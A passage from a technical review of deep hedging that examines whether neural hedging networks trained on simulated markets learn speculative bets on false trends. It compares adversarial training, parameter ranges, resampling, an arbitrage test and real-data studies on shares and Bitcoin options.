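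He et al. also tested their networks in markets whose parameters differed from the originals by up to 10%. Adversarial training helped about as much in these markets as it did on fresh paths from the original ones. But this test would not expose a false trend either, because changing a 5% trend by up to 10% still leaves it between 4.5% and 5.5%.

### Changing the weights and the paths together

In *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets*, Schneider, Looser and colleagues (2026) combined shifted paths with a second attack that gives more weight to paths on which the network loses money. They simulated eight consecutive periods in a Heston market whose trend and long-run variance changed steadily. They trained the networks on the first five periods, chose the attack sizes on the sixth, and tested on the last two. The table shows results for hedging a sold call, averaged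 over five training runs.

| Training | CVaR, nearer test period | CVaR, later test period | Average result, later test period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.95 | 8.99 | −4.53 |
| Changed weights | 7.24 | 8.13 | −4.56 |
| Shifted paths | 7.05 | 7.81 | −4.59 |
| Both | 6.64 | 7.27 | −4.57 |
| Both, with recent paths counting more | 6.60 | 7.22 | −4.58 |

The combined attack reduced CVaR in the later period by 19% but left the average result almost unchanged. If the ordinary network had been losing money by betting on a trend that had disappeared, removing that bet should have raised the average. The improvement therefore looks like lower sensitivity to bad paths. But a bet on a trend that continued into the test period could produce the same pattern, so the result does not rule out speculation.

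Changing the weights can in principle remove exploitation completely. If the attack can reach a martingale measure, a network with nothing to hedge has no reason to trade. Reaching one takes a relative entropy of only 0.0204 for the biased share and 0.0066 for a 5% trend over 30 days. Schneider and colleagues selected limits of 0.6 and 1.0 for the combined attacks, far more than either trend requires under both of the divergence measures they give as standard choices.

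When a strategy has an option to hedge, an attack can exploit more than speculation, because the option's seller loses from large price moves even if her hedge contains no speculation. In the Heston experiment, the changed weights made volatile paths more likely, and the shifts mostly made paths more volatile without moving their final prices much. An attack that concentrates on volatility may leave much of a false trend in place, so a researcher should repeat the empty-position test after adversarial training to check whether the strategy still bets on the trend.

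The same paper includes a test based on real share prices, although its test paths are simulated. The team fitted a separate model to each of three periods for five American companies, and trained networks on two versions of the earliest model. On paths from the 2024–2025 model, the combined attack lowered risk in six of the ten cases and made no difference in three. Choosing the attack sizes on paths from a later period's model is better than using more paths from the training simulator, because trading on a trend that has since ended no longer earns anything in the later period.

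### Ranges of parameters

An earlier approach varied the simulator's parameters instead of attacking its paths. Lütkebohmert, Schmidt and Sester (2021), in *Robust deep hedging*, estimated a model's parameters from many overlapping stretches of historical data and used the lowest and highest estimates as the limits of a range. Their simulator draws new parameters from this range at every time step.

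Training on a range of parameters does not remove a false trend if the range is centred on it. Suppose the probability that the share rises is drawn each day from between 50% and 70%. The share still rises on 60% of days, and a network maximising entropic utility still buys 0.203 of a share. Lütkebohmert and colleagues trained with a different objective, the average squared hedging error, which penalises gains as well as losses. That objective probably discourages speculation more than the range of parameters does.

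Drawing a parameter once per path can create a false profit. Suppose half the paths have a 60% chance of a rise every day and the other half have a 40% chance. On the first day the share has no expected gain. After one rise, the chance of another is 52%, and after five rises in a row it is 58%, so the network learns to buy shares that have risen. If the real share's moves are unpredictable, this profit comes only from the way the researcher represented uncertainty about the trend.

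Mueller and colleagues found this behaviour in an investment example. A strategy trained on paths that each had a fixed trend invested more heavily as its estimate of the trend became more certain, then adjusted slowly when the trend reversed. A strategy trained on changing trends put less weight on old returns and recovered faster, but it still traded on its estimate of the trend. Their hedging simulators had no trend, so the hedging experiments measured only sensitivity to volatility and correlation.

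Schmid and Oeltz (2025), in *Towards a fast and robust deep hedging approach*, trained one network on several simulated models and gave each model its own short list of adjustable numbers. To adapt the network to a new market, they refit only those numbers. Refitting so few numbers needs little data, but a short record can contain a trend that arose by chance.

### Resampling the evidence

*Uncertainty-Aware Strategies* (Buehler, Horvath and colleagues, 2025) treats random subsamples of the data as different possible markets. It scores a strategy in each one and applies a second risk measure to the scores, to penalise strategies that do badly in some of them. The paper reports that this works better than averaging all the models into one, and about as well as more elaborate Bayesian methods.

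The effect of resampling on speculation depends on which data the researcher resamples. The ten-year record has an average excess return of 10%, with a standard error of 6.3 percentage points. If she draws new ten-year records from its returns, the worst 5% of them have an average excess return of about −3%. A network judged on its worst 5% of markets would therefore not buy the share. It would not sell the share short either, because the worst 5% of markets for a short seller have an average excess return of 23%. Resampling removes the speculative position in this case because the record is too short to support it.

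Resampling simulated paths would barely reduce the bet. With 100,000 years of simulated trading, the standard error of the average return is only 0.06 percentage points, and even the worst 5% of resampled sets would have an average return of nearly 9.9%. Resampling the simulator's output cannot capture the uncertainty in the estimate used to build the simulator. The drawback of resampling the real record is that it also removes real premiums that the record is too short to confirm.

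### A second trader

Hirano and colleagues designed their arbitrage existence test to check option prices. In the test, one trader quotes prices for a call with strike 1.02 and a put with strike 0.98 on a share that starts at 1. A second trader, a network that has sold a call with strike 1, can trade the share and both quoted options over 20 steps and profit from mistakes in the quotes. If the network hedges at an implausibly low cost, the quoted prices are probably wrong.

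They compared quotes from the Black-Scholes formula with quotes from pricing networks, and also trained a network that could trade only the share. The table gives the cost of the hedge, measured as minus the entropic utility at λ = 1.

| Trading cost | Black-Scholes quotes | Network quotes | Share only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0174 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| 0.1% | 0.0189 | 0.0225 | 0.0228 |
| 1% | 0.0217 | 0.0228 | 0.0230 |

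With the lowest trading cost, the Black-Scholes quotes made the hedge 22% cheaper, a saving of 0.0050. Nearly all of this saving must be average profit from mispriced options. The call's payoff has a standard deviation of about 0.033, so at λ = 1 all of its risk adds only about 0.0005 to the cost, and even a perfect hedge could save no more than that.

The pricing networks' quotes pass this test, but they may not match real prices. These networks learn from the same simulated share as the hedging network, so if that share is less volatile than the real one, both traders will agree on an option price that is too low. The test compares option prices with the simulated share, so it can find contradictions within the simulator but not errors common to all its prices.

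### Real prices

Real price data does not contain the simulator's artefacts, but it is scarce. He and colleagues tested networks that hedged a sold put on the average price of a share, using shares in five large American companies. One simulator used parameters fitted to prices from the 250 trading days before March 2020. At 20% annual volatility, an annual trend estimated from one year of prices has a standard error of 20 percentage points, so this simulator could easily have contained a large false trend.

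The first test used a single price path for each company from 9 March 2020, with the share scaled to start at 10. Adversarial training improved the result for all five companies, and for Microsoft it reduced the loss from 4.34 to 0.56. The put alone cannot explain a loss of 4.34, because Microsoft's share never closed more than about a fifth below its starting price in those weeks. Most of the loss must have come from the network's own trades. The network may have bet heavily on a rising share, which would have lost money in that crash, or it may have traded badly because the prices were unlike any in its training. Training on an empty position in the same simulator would have helped distinguish these explanations.

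A second test used 300 overlapping 30-day windows, which cover only about 11 separate periods. Adversarial training with the fitted parameters again gave the best results for all five companies. Training over ranges of parameters had improved the results for every company in the first test, but in this one it worsened them for four of the five. A single stretch of real prices is therefore weak evidence for or against a training method.

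Kumar (2026), in *Deep Hedging Under Realistic Market Frictions*, used data on Bitcoin options from the Deribit exchange instead of simulated prices. The data cover the first day of each month from 2020 to 2024, and each episode consists of selling one option and hedging it hourly for up to a day. Kumar trained the networks on data up to December 2022 to minimise CVaR at 95%, and tested them on data from September 2023 to December 2024, a period that included a strong rise in the Bitcoin price. Results are in dollars per episode.

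| Strategy | Average result | CVaR at 95% | Trading cost | Trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta hedge | −38.82 | 885 | 9.70 | 20.4 |
| Delta hedge with a no-trade band | −30.16 | 864 | 7.91 | 2.5 |
| Recurrent network | −47.34 | 966 | 9.97 | 20.4 |
| Recurrent network, trading penalty | −47.24 | 977 | 9.43 | 20.4 |
| Feedforward network, larger penalty | −50.90 | 995 | 9.63 | 20.4 |

The no-trade band leaves the hedge unchanged until it differs enough from delta. All three networks had a worse average result and CVaR than the simple delta hedge, although the two with a trading penalty spent slightly less on trading. The 11,546 test episodes come from only 16 days, and options on the same day share one Bitcoin price path. Kumar allows for this and estimates the gap between the penalised recurrent network and the delta hedge at 8.42, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 17.21.

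The ranking also depends on the market. In the calmer months from January to August 2023, the band still saved money on trading, but its average result was −5.06, compared with −4.94 for the delta hedge. Kumar does not report the networks' results for those months, so the study does not show whether they do better in a calm market.

These networks were trained only on real data and still did badly on it, so a simulator's artefacts cannot explain their losses. Kumar suggests that they had too little training data and no built-in way to refrain from trading. The 8,922 training episodes come from about three dozen days, and the CVaR objective used only the worst 13 episodes in each batch of 256. The objective also rewarded cost savings only weakly, since the 1.79 that the band saves is just 0.2% of the delta hedge's CVaR. The networks may also have learned a chance trend from the training days.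 Kumar does not report their average holdings relative to delta, which would show whether they were taking a directional position in Bitcoin.

A good result on real data does not rule out exploitation either. A network that has learned from a false trend to buy shares will make money whenever the market rises during the test period, which happens about half the time even if the true trend is zero. Zernikov's agents beat the delta hedge in eight of nine years partly because the index mostly rose.

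A researcher could learn more by training one network on the original simulated paths and another on paths without the false profit, then running both on the same real prices. She could compare the difference between their gains with the difference the simulator predicts. For a 5% trend, she would still need about 36 years of data to tell the predicted difference from zero. Larger false profits are much easier to refute. With the one-year calls priced at 20% volatility on a share whose actual volatility is 15%, the simulator predicts a profit six standard deviations above zero, so a single losing year in the real trade would contradict the prediction.
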